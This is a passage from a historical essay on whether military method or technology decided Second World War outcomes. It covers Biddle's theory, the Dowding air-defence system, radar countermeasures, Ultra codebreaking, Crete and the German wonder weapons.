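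The modern system also applies to how a commander arranges a whole front. A defender keeps few troops at the front, prepares positions to a great depth and holds back reserves. An attacker who breaks the first line then has to fight through the positions behind it while the reserves gather. The attacker concentrates forces in one place and accepts weakness in most others. Biddle measures success by the ground each side takes or holds, the losses on both sides, and the time it takes. He expects better weapons to make little difference between two armies that have mastered the system, but he expects an army that hasn't mastered it to suffer more and more as weapons improve.

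Biddle first tested his theory on cases where the usual explanations make a clear prediction. In Operation Michael, neither side had many more men and the weapons of 1918 favoured the defender, so those explanations would predict another stalemate. The Germans broke through, Biddle argues, because they used most of the modern system and the British defence was too shallow.

Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, was the reverse. The British attacked with more than 1,000 tanks after about 2,000 bombers had struck the German positions, so both numbers and technology favoured a breakthrough. They gained about seven miles and lost between 300 and 500 tanks. The German defences were some ten miles deep, with reserves behind them, and the British armour advanced in dense columns that had left much of their infantry behind. (Biddle's third case was the Gulf War of 1991, where he thought American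 technology was so effective because of Iraqi mistakes.)

His statistical tests were less direct, because the available data on wars and battles did not record how each side had fought. He showed that the standard measures of military strength predicted results about as well as a coin toss, and he checked whether results had become more unequal over time, as his theory implies. This is reasonable evidence against explaining results by numbers or equipment alone, but it does not show that force employment explains the rest.

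Other statistical studies support Biddle only in part. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles from 1600 to 1973, and their results went against the emphasis on technology in the literature of the time. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), however, compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as explanations of who wins wars between states, and found capability the strongest and most consistent predictor. Both findings could be right if skill decides many battles and greater strength decides most long wars. The historian Lawrence Freedman raised a related criticism in 2005, asking whether Biddle had a theory of battle or a theory of war. Germany lost both world wars even though it used the modern system about as well as anyone.

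It is also difficult to rate an army's methods without being influenced by how the battle ended. The modern system has many parts and no army carries out all of them, so a historian can nearly always find a lapse on the losing side. The French at Sedan had defensive depth in some places, their reserves arrived late, and their artillery performed very well until its crews fled. A historian who did not know the result might have rated them fairly well.

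### Whether machine and method can be ranked

Many historians would object that it makes no sense to say method mattered more than hardware, because the new doctrine could not have worked without the new machines. The spring offensives of 1918 had almost everything in Biddle's system but still stalled, because soldiers on foot could not exploit a gap before the defenders closed it. Tanks and lorries provided the necessary speed, and radio let commanders direct them while they moved. At Cambrai, the surprise bombardment also depended partly on tanks to crush the wire.

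Suppose an army with neither tanks nor the new methods gains 2 km in an attack, an army with tanks alone gains 5 km, one with the methods alone gains 20 km, and one with both gains 100 km. Tanks then add 3 km for an army without the methods and 80 km for an army that already has them. Neither figure is a more correct measure of the tanks' contribution, because most of the gain comes from having both.

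That objection is right about why armoured warfare worked, but it does not explain why Germany won in 1940. Both sides had tanks, and the French ones were on average better armed and armoured. The larger differences were in radios, organisation, the use of aircraft, and where each commander had put his forces. Tanks were still very likely necessary for the German victory. If Germany alone had had none, it would probably have failed to defeat France that summer, as it had in the spring of 1918.

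Germany's opponents eventually learned the method too. In November 1942 Soviet tank and mechanised corps broke through weak Romanian armies on both sides of Stalingrad and surrounded the German Sixth Army in about five days. This was 30 months after Sedan, slightly less than the 34 months Germany had taken to answer *Dreadnought* with a ship of its own. The Soviet Union had owned thousands of tanks all along, but it had to rebuild its armoured forces and train new commanders, many of them during the fighting.

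## Radar, codebreaking and air defence in the Second World War

Britain and Germany both had radar when the war began. Radar finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. The German sets were better in several ways, but Britain had an organisation that could turn an echo into an order to a pilot within minutes. This organisation and the Allied codebreaking effort are probably the best historical examples of a lead in processing information rather than in firepower.

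### A raid on London

On the morning of 15 September 1940, German aircraft gathered over northern France to attack London. Large formations took a long time to assemble, and British coastal radar detected this one at about eleven o'clock.

The Chain Home radar stations supplied information to the Dowding system, named after Hugh Dowding, the head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command. According to Dowding's *The Battle of Britain* (1946), the stations stood about 30 miles apart and had an average range of about 80 miles, but they could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles detected aircraft flying lower. Radar estimates of the number of aircraft in a large formation could be wrong by 300 or 400 per cent.

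The Chain Home stations telephoned their reports to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Neighbouring stations often reported the same aircraft in slightly different places, so the staff compared the reports and worked out a single track for each formation. They also had to decide which aircraft were British, and Dowding considered this their hardest and most important task. Officers from Bomber Command and Coastal Command, who knew where their own aircraft were flying, sat with them.

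The staff then telephoned each track simultaneously to operations rooms at headquarters, in the regional groups and in the smaller sectors, where plotters moved counters across a map table. The colour of each counter showed the five-minute period in which they had placed it, and they removed it after fifteen minutes so that nobody acted on an old position.

Keith Park, who commanded the group defending south-east England, decided how many fighters to send against a raid and from which sectors. The sector controllers chose the squadrons and directed them by radio. The Chain Home radars faced the sea, so when the raid crossed the coast about half an hour later, the volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked it by eye and ear.

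The controllers also had to know where their own fighters were. Selected fighters automatically transmitted a signal for 15 seconds every minute, and ground stations took bearings on it. The controllers used a simple code in which "vector 230" meant a course of 230 degrees and "angels 18" a height of 18,000 feet. When the Germans seemed to be listening, Dowding added a false figure, so that "angels 18" meant 21,000 feet. More than once, German fighters that came to dive on a British patrol found it above them.

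By the time the bombers reached London, 23 squadrons had taken off to meet them. Counting a larger raid that afternoon, Germany lost about 60 aircraft that day and Britain just under 30.

### Why the network mattered more than the sets

A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 80 miles in 24 minutes. A squadron at readiness had five minutes to take off and needed well over ten more to climb to 20,000 feet. Telephoning, sorting and deciding had to fit into the remaining time. If a report of the bombers' position took four minutes to reach the controller, they had already moved more than 13 miles.

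Chain Home was crude even by the standards of 1940. Its bearings could be wrong by up to 12 degrees, or about 17 miles at a distance of 80 miles. But it usually measured range to within about a kilometre, so the filter room could draw an arc around each of two stations and place the aircraft where the arcs crossed. The German Würzburg radar, which entered service that year, was far more precise, and a later, larger version measured range to within about 15 metres.

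Germany had nothing like the British network at first. In December 1939 its radar detected 22 British bombers heading for Wilhelmshaven when they were still more than 100 kilometres away. The navy's warning took about 20 minutes to reach the air force's fighters, and an air force unit initially refused to believe a separate warning. The fighters still caught the bombers, and Britain lost 12. Even a slow system could work against unescorted bombers in clear weather. The comparison with Britain is a little unfair, because Germany was on the attack in 1940 and had less need of air defence.

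The Germans knew about the British radar stations and bombed several on 12 August. Most were working again within hours, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, soon doubted that such attacks were worthwhile. German intelligence also expected ground control to tie British fighters to their home areas, but it allowed Park to concentrate them.

The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System* argues that without the system the Battle of Britain would have been lost, however good the aircraft and pilots. It quotes Churchill's view that "all the ascendancy of the Hurricanes and Spitfires would have been fruitless" without it. Neither the association nor Churchill is neutral, but the timing of interceptions supports their view. Without the system, the RAF would have had to keep patrols in the air all day, and many would have been in the wrong place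 or short of fuel when a raid arrived.

### Losses and production

The Battle of Britain lasted from July to October 1940. Historians count losses in different ways, so the figures below are approximate.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, July–October 1940 | 915–1,020 from Fighter Command; 1,550–1,750 in all | 1,730–1,980 |
| Single-engined fighters built, July–October 1940 | about 1,900 | about 750 |
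| All aircraft built in 1940 | about 15,000 | 10,200–10,800 |

At the start of the war, Britain was producing only about four Hurricanes and Spitfires a day, and in May 1940 it lost 250 Hurricanes in ten days. By the summer, it was building far more fighters than it lost, and trained pilots were scarcer than aircraft. The Air Ministry later said that the fighter squadrons were stronger at the end of the Battle of Britain than at the beginning. Dowding thought this dangerously complacent, since most squadrons had become little more than training units.

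Dowding was less reliable on German losses. He presented the British claims as an honest approximation, but they totalled about 2,700 aircraft, roughly 50 percent more than Germany lost.

There is a good case that the Dowding system decided the air battle, but a weaker one that it decided the war. If Fighter Command had been losing, it could have withdrawn to airfields north of London, beyond the effective range of German single-engined fighters. The Germans would still have had to cross the Channel, mostly in converted river barges, against the Royal Navy.

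### Radio beams and metal strips

The system did not work at night. The small radar sets that fighters could carry had a range of three and a half miles at most, according to a later despatch in The Gazette. A controller on the ground therefore had to bring the fighter within about three miles of a bomber, and neither the coastal radar nor the observers could locate the bomber precisely enough. German night bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. Until better radar arrived, stopping the bombers from finding their targets was easier than shooting them down.

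German bomber crews navigated at night by radio beams. A transmitter sent out two overlapping signals, dots on one side and dashes on the other, which merged into a steady tone along the centre line. The pilot followed the tone until a second beam, crossing the first, marked the target. In June 1940 R. V. Jones, a young physicist in British air intelligence, worked out what the Germans were doing, and an aircraft found the beams within days. The British then built transmitters that added false signals, making the centre line hard to find. These transmitters were ready by the time the heavy night raids began in September, so the first beam system gave the Germans an advantage for almost no time.

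Germany already had a second, more accurate radio beam system for guiding bombers, and used it to direct the leading aircraft to Coventry on 14 November 1940. British technicians had set that night's jammers to the wrong audible tone, so the German receivers filtered it out. The raid killed about 570 people. The jamming improved over the winter, and when the Germans introduced a third system, the British interfered with it almost immediately, using a BBC television transmitter. The contest ended in May 1941, when most of the bombers left for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

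Two years later, Britain was bombing Germany by night and the Germans had a radar network of their own. They had divided the approaches into boxes, and in each box a controller used radar to guide one fighter at a time towards a bomber. From May 1942 the British sent their bombers through a few boxes in a dense stream, which overwhelmed the controllers. In July 1943 they also began to drop metal strips to confuse German radar.

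A Würzburg radar transmitted at 560 megahertz, a wavelength of 300 ÷ 560 ≈ 0.54 metres. A metal strip half that length, about 27 centimetres, reflects the signal strongly. Thousands of strips drifting down produced so many echoes that operators could not pick out the bombers. Britain had been ready to use the strips since the spring of 1942 but held back for more than a year, afraid that Germany would copy them. German engineers had already thought of the strips and kept them secret for fear that Britain would do the same.

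The British first used the strips against Hamburg. Earlier raids on the city had cost them about 6% of the bombers sent.

| Raid on Hamburg, 1943 | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

The raids killed between 34,000 and 43,000 people. British losses nearly tripled within ten days, although a violent thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last night. The Germans had begun to send single-seat fighters over the burning city, where pilots could see the bombers by the light of fires and searchlights. Controllers also stopped guiding individual fighters and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bomber stream was heading, so that fighters could join the stream and find their own targets. By early 1944 many fighters carried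 a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips did not affect.

Raids on Berlin between November 1943 and March 1944 cost the British 5.8% of the aircraft sent, about as much as Hamburg before the strips. On 30–31 March they lost 95 of 795 bombers on the way to and from Nuremberg. The strips had therefore given Britain a clear advantage for perhaps four to six months. (In July 1944 a German crew landed in Suffolk by mistake with the new radar on board, and the British were jamming it within two weeks.)

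### How Britain read Enigma

The metal strips were obvious to every German radar operator, but Germany never established that Britain was reading its most important ciphers. The British called this intelligence Ultra, and much of it came from messages enciphered on the Enigma machine.

When an operator typed a letter on an Enigma machine, current ran through a plugboard and rotating wheels and lit up a different letter. The wheels moved with each keystroke, so the substitution changed each time. A common version used ten plugboard cables and three wheels chosen from a set of five, which allowed about 1.6 × 10²⁰ starting arrangements. Each German network changed its arrangement, or key, every day.

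The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, usually began by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report. An Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could slide the guess along the message and reject any position where a guessed letter lined up with the same letter in the message. For a guess of 20 letters, this removed about 1 − (25/26)²⁰ ≈ 54% of the wrong positions. Each remaining position gave pairs of plain and enciphered letters. An electromechanical machine called the bombe used these pairs to test the wheel settings and discarded those that led to a contradiction, such as one letter being plugged to two others. The staff tested the remaining settings by hand. Once they had the key, they could read everything sent on that message's network until the key changed at midnight.

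German operators' mistakes helped the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, recalled that the German air force was the most careless and that breaking the army and navy keys also required captured material. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence in the war. Polish mathematicians had built an early version of the bombe in the 1930s, and by Hinsley's account the British one was about 15 times as powerful. Germany at times used about 50 Enigma keys at once, and Bletchley could solve the ones it prioritised by breakfast. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944.

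*Intelligence Lessons Learned From The Battle For Crete May 1941* (Perlberg, 1992) describes how Bletchley Park handled German army and air force messages. A section called Hut 6 decrypted them and passed the German text to Hut 3, where translators and military advisers judged what it meant and who should receive it. They then enciphered a report and sent it to the commander by radio. Commanders received what Bletchley thought they needed and could not request specific information.

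Britain also had to hide the source of its intelligence. Before attacking a supply ship that a decrypt had revealed, it sent an aircraft or submarine for the enemy to see nearby. Hinsley said the enemy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. These precautions slowed the use of Ultra but helped Britain keep its advantage from 1941 to the end of the war.

In the first half of 1942 the Germans also read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, from which their general Erwin Rommel learned a great deal about the British army he was fighting. Ultra was also slow to become useful. In a lecture at King's College London, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) dismissed the idea that Ultra had any value in the Battle of Britain or the night bombing that followed. That seems a little too strong, because a decrypted Enigma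 message had given Jones one of his first clues to the beams.

### Crete

In May 1941, two weeks before the attack, Ultra gave Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealand general who commanded Crete for Britain, most of Germany's plan to capture the island from the air. A message of 6 May, which *The Battle of Crete 1941* reproduces, listed the three airfields that parachute troops would seize and the forces that would follow. Freyberg had about 40,000 soldiers, and Germany landed about 22,000. On 12 May his headquarters told its officers, "If the aerodromes hold out, as they will, the whole plan will fail."

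The defenders of Crete nearly defeated the German airborne invasion on its first day, 20 May 1941. They shot many of the paratroopers as they came down, and the Germans suffered more than 1,800 casualties. But the battalion commander at Maleme airfield had lost contact with at least two of his four companies, and no reinforcements had reached him, so he withdrew that night. The next day some 40 transport aircraft landed about 650 fresh German troops, and by 1 June the Allies had left Crete.

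The defenders had no fighter protection and few heavy weapons, having left most of them behind in Greece. Perlberg also emphasises the lack of radios and thinks the Allies might have won if their units could have talked to each other. They knew what the German high command intended but not what was happening on a hill a few miles away, which was the kind of information the Dowding system had supplied well.

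The Spectator (1991) printed a claim that secrecy deserves more of the blame because Freyberg had orders not to act on anything he knew only from Ultra. Such an order could have stopped him from moving troops to Maleme, but the paper of 12 May shows that his officers at least knew the airfields were the main target.

The intelligence was also less complete than its admirers suggest. According to *The Battle of Crete 1941*, Bletchley mixed decrypts with guesswork and forecast an invasion force of 30,000 to 35,000, with 10,000 coming by sea. Only two small flotillas set out, and the Royal Navy destroyed one and scattered the other. NZHistory's *The Battle for Crete, 1941* says uncertainty about the size of the sea landing affected where Freyberg placed his men. Once the fighting started, Bletchley missed both the scale of the first day's German losses and the Germans' decision to send everything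 to Maleme.

Milan's *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016) quotes Stuart Milner-Barry of Hut 6, who called Crete "the greatest disappointment of the war". Hinsley also remembered anger about Crete at Bletchley but came to think it was possibly mistaken. The warning from Enigma decrypts did lead to very heavy German losses in the invasion, and Germany never attempted another airborne attack on that scale.

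### Did Ultra shorten the war or decide it?

Hinsley's 1993 talk is the source of a much-repeated estimate that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. In 1942 decrypts helped the British sink the ships carrying Rommel's fuel and ammunition. Without the decrypts, Hinsley thought, Rommel would have taken Egypt, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. They would also have lost more ships to U-boats in the Atlantic and planned the Normandy landings without reliable knowledge of where the German divisions were. Hinsley concluded that they could not have invaded France before 1946, and that by then they would have faced stronger coastal defences, jet aircraft and better submarines.

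The North African part is the most convincing because historians can check which decrypts reached which commander and what happened next. The British commander, Claude Auchinleck, also said at the time that Rommel would have got through to Cairo without the decrypts. The later steps are much less certain because, like Holtzendorff's calculation of 1916, they assume that everyone else would have carried on much as before.

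The Soviet Union is the largest omission. By June 1944 its army had driven the Germans out of most of its territory, and it might well have reached Berlin before 1946 without a landing in France. Hinsley raised this possibility in 1992 but thought the question could not be answered. The atomic bomb is another difficulty. It was ready by August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. When asked about it in 1993, Hinsley said it lay outside proper counterfactual history but agreed there was a high chance that the Allies would have used it on Germany. A delay of four years is therefore hard to defend, and even two years would require both the Soviet advance and the bomb to have had surprisingly little effect. A delay of several months, or perhaps a year, seems more likely.

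John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, also thinks Ultra hastened victory by less than some have claimed. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, he says "intelligence never wins a war on its own".

By Hinsley's account, Ultra shortened the war but did not decide it. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and the Soviet Union withstood the first German offensives without any that Hinsley knew of. Once the United States had joined Britain and the Soviet Union, he thought, Germany was bound to lose in the end. Even at El Alamein in October 1942, where the British knew how short of supplies Rommel was, Hinsley gave more weight to their advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. The British won the battle, but Rommel still escaped to Tunisia.

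## The German wonder weapons of 1944 and 1945

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, began promising in 1943 that new weapons would turn the war in Germany's favor and avenge the bombing of its cities. Between the spring and autumn of 1944, Germany sent the world's first rocket fighter, jet fighter, cruise missile and ballistic missile into action, but it still surrendered in May 1945. The historian Michael Neufeld argues in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* that the weapons came too early, although several German generals later blamed Hitler for delaying them and the belief that they came too late has been popular ever since.

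### The V-1 and its launch sites

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that carried about 850 kilograms of explosive up to 150 miles. The V stood for *Vergeltungswaffe*, or vengeance weapon. A gyrocompass kept it on course, and a small propeller on its nose turned in flight and triggered a dive after a set number of turns. The V-1 was cheap to build, but it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city.

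The British had more than a year's warning of Germany's long-range weapons. *Preemptive Defense* (Gruen, 1998), a US Air Force history, describes how reports reached them from late 1942. In March 1943 hidden microphones picked up a captured German general talking about rocket tests, and by June aerial photographs showed rockets at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, thought the rockets were a hoax. British experts knew mainly about solid fuel, which would have required a rocket weighing some 70 tons. The German rocket used liquid fuel and weighed about 13 tons. In August the Royal Air Force sent 596 bombers to Peenemünde and lost 40.

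That autumn, photographs of northern France showed launching ramps for pilotless aircraft, most of them pointing at London. The Allies called them ski sites, after the shape of the storage buildings, and began bombing them in December under the code name Crossbow. By the end of April 1944 most were unusable. But the Germans had already begun to build simpler, better hidden sites from prefabricated parts. The Allies first spotted one on 27 April and had found 66 by 12 June, yet they hardly attacked them before the V-1 offensive began. Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, suspected in his official despatch, *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948), that officers were so relieved to have dealt with the ski sites that they did not take the new ones seriously enough.

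American commanders disliked using heavy bombers on these targets. To find a better method, they built replica ski sites in Florida and attacked them with every kind of aircraft they had. Fighter-bombers flying at treetop height did as much damage as heavy bombers, at less cost and risk. The British air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, thought the tests unrealistic and insisted on bombing from high altitude. The results in France supported the American view. By Gruen's account, Britain's heavy bombers flew nearly a sixth of the Crossbow sorties before the Normandy landings but never did damage that would take two months to repair.

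Once the V-1s were flying, bombing the launch sites achieved little. Hill's staff never found a statistical relationship between these attacks and the rate of fire, because the Germans had more sites than missiles. Attacks on storage depots worked better. After British bombers hit one on 7 July, the rate fell from about 100 missiles a day to fewer than 70, but only for about ten days.

The Allies dropped roughly 120,000 tons of bombs on Crossbow targets, more than five times the combined weight of the warheads on all the V-1s and V-2s Germany fired. In July and August 1944 the campaign took about a fifth of the Allied heavy bomber effort. This diversion was probably the V-1's main military achievement. Even so, the Allies continued to support their armies in Normandy and bomb German oil plants.

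### How the defence caught up

The first few V-1s reached England on 13 June 1944, a week after the Normandy landings. The main attack began on the night of 15 June, with more than 200 missiles in 24 hours. The Air Ministry had once told Hill to prepare for two missiles an hour from each of 100 sites, but Germany managed about 100 a day in total.

The V-1 was hard to stop. It crossed the English coast at about 340 miles an hour and was still accelerating. Fighters had about five minutes to catch it before it reached a belt of anti-aircraft guns on the hills south of London, backed by balloons trailing steel cables. The newest Spitfires and Tempests were slightly faster than the missile, especially after mechanics had removed their armour and polished their surfaces. Hitler had reportedly seen a captured Spitfire fail to keep up with a V-1, but it was an old model. The guns did worse than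 the fighters because the V-1s flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, which was too high for the light guns and too low for the heavy ones, whose crews could not turn them fast enough.

Fighter pilots and gunners also got in each other's way. Pilots chased missiles into the gun belt and came under fire, and gunners had to hold back when fighters were near. By 13 July the defences had brought down 1,192 missiles, and fighters accounted for 883 of them. Hill saw results improving but thought the quarrel between pilots and gunners would soon stop progress. One of his staff officers, Geoffrey Ambler, proposed moving every gun to the coast, where the gunners' radar would work better and they could use proximity fuzes. These fuzes burst a shell when it passed close to its target and were too dangerous to use over towns.

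Hill approved the move to the coast on the day Ambler proposed it, without asking his superiors. Engineers were already building permanent gun positions inland, and in another week it would have been too late. Some 23,000 men and women moved to the coast with their guns and stores, and all the heavy guns were in action there by dawn on 17 July. The Air Ministry told Hill that he should have asked first and that he would take the blame if the move failed.

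For a week the move seemed to be failing, because it had split the fighters' hunting area in two. Then the guns improved quickly. New American radar sets, which had started arriving in late June, helped a great deal, as did electrical aiming computers and the gunners' new freedom to train whenever they were not firing.

| 1944 | Brought down | Reached London |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 June | 23% | 51% |
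| 13 June – 15 July | about 40% | about half |
| 17–23 July | less than the week before | 43% |
| 24–30 July | highest weekly share so far | just over a quarter |
| Mid-August | 50–75% | about one in seven |
| 28 August | 93% | 4% |

The table uses Hill's figures, which are shares of slightly different totals. Some are shares of the missiles that crossed the coast, others of those that came within reach of the defences, and the one-in-seven figure is a share of all missiles launched in the last three weeks. The defences still clearly improved. In their first week on the coast, the guns destroyed 17% of the missiles that entered their belt, and in the last week of August they destroyed 74%.

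The V-1's advantage lasted two months if it began on 15 June and ended in mid-August, when the defences could stop at least half the missiles in any weather. It lasted six weeks if the defences were already good enough at the end of July, and nearly eleven if only the results of 28 August count as good enough. The lead time, counted from the first powered test in December 1942, had been about 18 months. For the last seven of those months, the British had known about the launching ramps and could plan against them.

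Allied armies captured the launching areas at the beginning of September. After that the Germans fired V-1s at England from aircraft and later from the Netherlands, in much smaller numbers. The missiles killed about 6,200 people in Britain. By mid-July they had destroyed 13,000 houses but hit nothing vital to the war. Churchill was alarmed enough to propose using poison gas on German cities, but reluctantly gave up the idea after the British Chiefs of Staff advised against it.

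### Fritz X and its radio link

An earlier German weapon, Fritz X, lost its advantage to jamming. It was an armour-piercing bomb of about 1.4 tonnes with fins and a radio receiver. A bomb-aimer in the aircraft that dropped it watched a flare in its tail and steered it with a small joystick. On 9 September 1943, two of these bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma* on its way to surrender to the Allies, killing more than 1,200 men. Over the following week, others badly damaged a British battleship and two cruisers off Salerno.

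The radio link could use any of 18 channels. The first Allied jammers were not much use, because an operator had to find the right channel during the bomb's fall, which lasted well under a minute. British engineers then exploited the fact that the receiver converted the signal on any channel to the same internal frequency, about 3 megahertz. A strong transmission at that frequency could disrupt any bomb, so the operator no longer needed to know its channel.

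Ships carried this jammer from early 1944, so the bomb had roughly four to six months without it. How much the jamming contributed is uncertain. Allied fighters also shot down many of the few crews trained to guide the bomb, whose aircraft were easy targets because they had to fly slowly and steadily during guidance.

### The V-2, which nobody could stop

The V-2 was a 14-metre rocket that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen and carried a one-tonne warhead up to about 200 miles. It climbed to some 50 miles and came down faster than sound, so people near the impact heard it only after the explosion. Crews fired it from mobile launchers that aircraft seldom found. The Allies could not shoot it down at any point during the war.

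In July 1943 Hitler watched a film of a test flight and declared that the rocket could decide the war. The army's rocket chief, Walter Dornberger, had said much the same in 1939, when he expected it to land within a kilometre of its target and wanted to use it against warehouses, airfields and railway yards. He began to recommend it for bombarding London only in 1941, after the German air force had suffered heavy losses over Britain.

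Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s between 8 September 1944 and the end of March 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp. Hitler had wanted more than 100 a day at London alone, but the average for all targets was about 15. Many broke up in flight, and those that arrived often missed by several kilometres. Each V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1. Even if every rocket had arrived, the campaign would have delivered about 3,000 tons of warheads, compared with the more than 2,500 tons of bombs that British bombers dropped on one factory town, Rüsselsheim, in two nights.

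V-2 rockets killed about 5,000 people, according to Neufeld in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), but more people died making them. After the Allied air raids of 1943, Germany moved assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen, where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp worked and at first also slept. Up to 25,000 prisoners died in Dora and its sub-camps, roughly 30% of those who passed through. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2 programme, more than three for every rocket fired.

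The Allies never had a countermeasure to the V-2, but Germany gained almost nothing from it because the rocket was inaccurate and expensive, carried a small warhead and was available only in low numbers. The lack of a defence even helped the Allies in one way, since they had far less reason to divert forces against the V-2 than against the V-1 when little they could do would have made any difference.

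### Jet and rocket fighters

The Me 163, a rocket fighter, entered combat in May 1944 and was much faster than any Allied aircraft. It ran out of fuel in about five minutes and then had to glide home. Its speed also gave pilots only a moment to aim at a bomber before overtaking it. American pilots learned to attack it while it was gliding or to wait for it near its airfield. Germany built more than 300 of them, and they probably shot down fewer than 20 aircraft.

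The Me 262, a jet fighter, was a much better weapon. It was about 100 miles an hour faster than the best American escort fighter, and its four heavy cannon could destroy a bomber in one pass. Its weakness was the engine. The turbine blades of a jet engine spin in very hot gas, and Germany was short of the nickel and chromium needed to make steel that could withstand the heat. It used substitutes, and an engine usually lasted 10 to 25 hours before it needed an overhaul or replacement. The pilot also had to move the throttle slowly or the engine might catch fire or stop, so he could not accelerate quickly to escape the Allied fighters that attacked as he came in to land.

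The Me 262's engine was not ready for mass production until about the middle of 1944. This probably delayed the aircraft more than Hitler's demand that year that it serve as a bomber, which is the usual explanation for its late arrival.

Fuel shortages affected the Me 262 largely through pilot training. The jet burned a diesel-like fuel that was easier to get than aviation petrol, but trainee pilots flew ordinary aircraft that needed petrol. Allied bombing cut aviation petrol output at Germany's synthetic fuel plants from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to about 5,000 in September. By then new German fighter pilots had little more than 100 hours of flying training, about a third as much as their opponents.

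Germany built about 1,400 Me 262s, of which perhaps 300 saw combat. In one of their largest actions, on 18 March 1945, 37 of them attacked about 1,200 American bombers. The jets shot down about a dozen bombers and lost three of their own, an excellent ratio for the Germans, but the Americans lost only 1% of their force. Britain also had a jet, the Meteor, which entered service in July 1944, the same month as the Me 262. It was slower, and the British used it against V-1s.

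### The Type XXI submarine

The Type XXI U-boat was supposed to restart the Atlantic campaign that Dönitz had lost in May 1943. It had a streamlined hull and about three times the battery capacity of older U-boats, so it was about as fast underwater as they were on the surface. It could chase a convoy without surfacing and outrun many of the escorts.

To save time, Albert Speer's armaments ministry put production of the Type XXI submarine under Otto Merker, who had made fire engines but never built a ship. Inland steel firms made the hull in eight sections, barges carried them to the coast, and three shipyards welded them together. Many early sections did not fit together, and the yards had to rebuild them. One boat, launched in April 1944 in time for Hitler's birthday, was so unfinished that tugs took it straight to a dock.

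The ministry had planned to complete about 30 Type XXI U-boats a month. The navy commissioned 118 between June 1944 and the surrender, or about 11 a month, and then found faults in the engines and hydraulics. Allied bombers attacked the yards and the canals that carried the sections, and mines in the Baltic interrupted the crews' training. Because of these delays, only two boats had begun war patrols when Germany surrendered, so nobody learned how well the Allies would have coped with them in battle.

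### Too late or too early

The claim that the weapons came too late assumes that Germany could have had them sooner and that they would then have worked. The first assumption is weak for the V-2. Much of the story of its delay comes from Dornberger's memoirs, in which Hitler first neglects the rocket and then dreams that it will never reach England. Gruen repeats the story of the dream and says it delayed the rocket by two months. Neufeld, who used the rocket programme's own papers in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, doubts that the dream happened. He finds that Hitler's scepticism in 1940 delayed development by only a few months. It mainly slowed construction of a factory for a missile that had never flown. A factory finished on time would have stood idle, because the rocket was not ready for production as a weapon until 1944. One persistent fault was that the rocket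 burst in the air before reaching its target. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the British official history, Dornberger knew he had to fix this before the rocket could go into service.

Neufeld argues instead that the technology was too new. Jet engines wore out in hours, and a ballistic missile needed much better guidance and a nuclear warhead, which Germany never came close to building. This explanation fits the V-2 and the two fighters well. An earlier Me 262 would presumably have had an even worse engine.

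It fits the V-1 less well, because the missile was simple and worked about as intended. Germany had planned to start firing in January 1944, when Hill's defence was still only a plan and the American radar sets were months away, so the window could have been much longer than two months. More people would have died in London. But the heavier bombing of 1940 and 1941 had not forced Britain to make peace, and the V-1 was too inaccurate to do serious damage to an invasion fleet. Frederick Morgan, the British general planning the Normandy landings, judged in late 1943 that the V-weapons would cause trouble but were unlikely to ruin the invasion.

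The Type XXI submarine does not fit either, because its bigger batteries and better hull shape were not exotic, and a navy could have ordered such a boat years before. Here it is reasonable to say "too late", although by 1944 the Allies were building merchant ships so much faster than they were losing them that a few dozen good submarines would have needed a long time to matter.

A weapon may also be both "too early" and "too late", if it needs three more years of development and the country building it has only one year left. Neufeld argues more broadly that Germany had lost the war by the end of 1941, when it was fighting the British Commonwealth, the Soviet Union and the United States at once. If he is right, the date of the V-2 hardly matters, since no plausible version of it could have offset the Allies' advantage in men and production.

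It is harder to say whether Germany would have fought better without these weapons. Neufeld thinks the money should have gone into conventional aircraft, and a widely quoted American estimate equates the effort spent on the V-weapons with 24,000 fighters. Hill considered a similar trade in his despatch in The Gazette and called the question "misleadingly simple". Several thousand more fighters would have been useless without pilots, ground crews, bases and aviation fuel, and Germany did not have enough of these for the fighters it already owned. A decision in 1942 to build more fighters and train pilots for them might have greatly increased Allied bomber losses, but by 1944 the extra aircraft would probably have sat unused.

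## How the Allies organised science for war

While Germany put much of its research effort into a few spectacular weapons, the United States set up an organisation to develop hundreds of devices at once. Hardly anyone expected any one of them to win the war alone. This is the closest historical case to a country having an advantage in inventing, rather than just having one invention.

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

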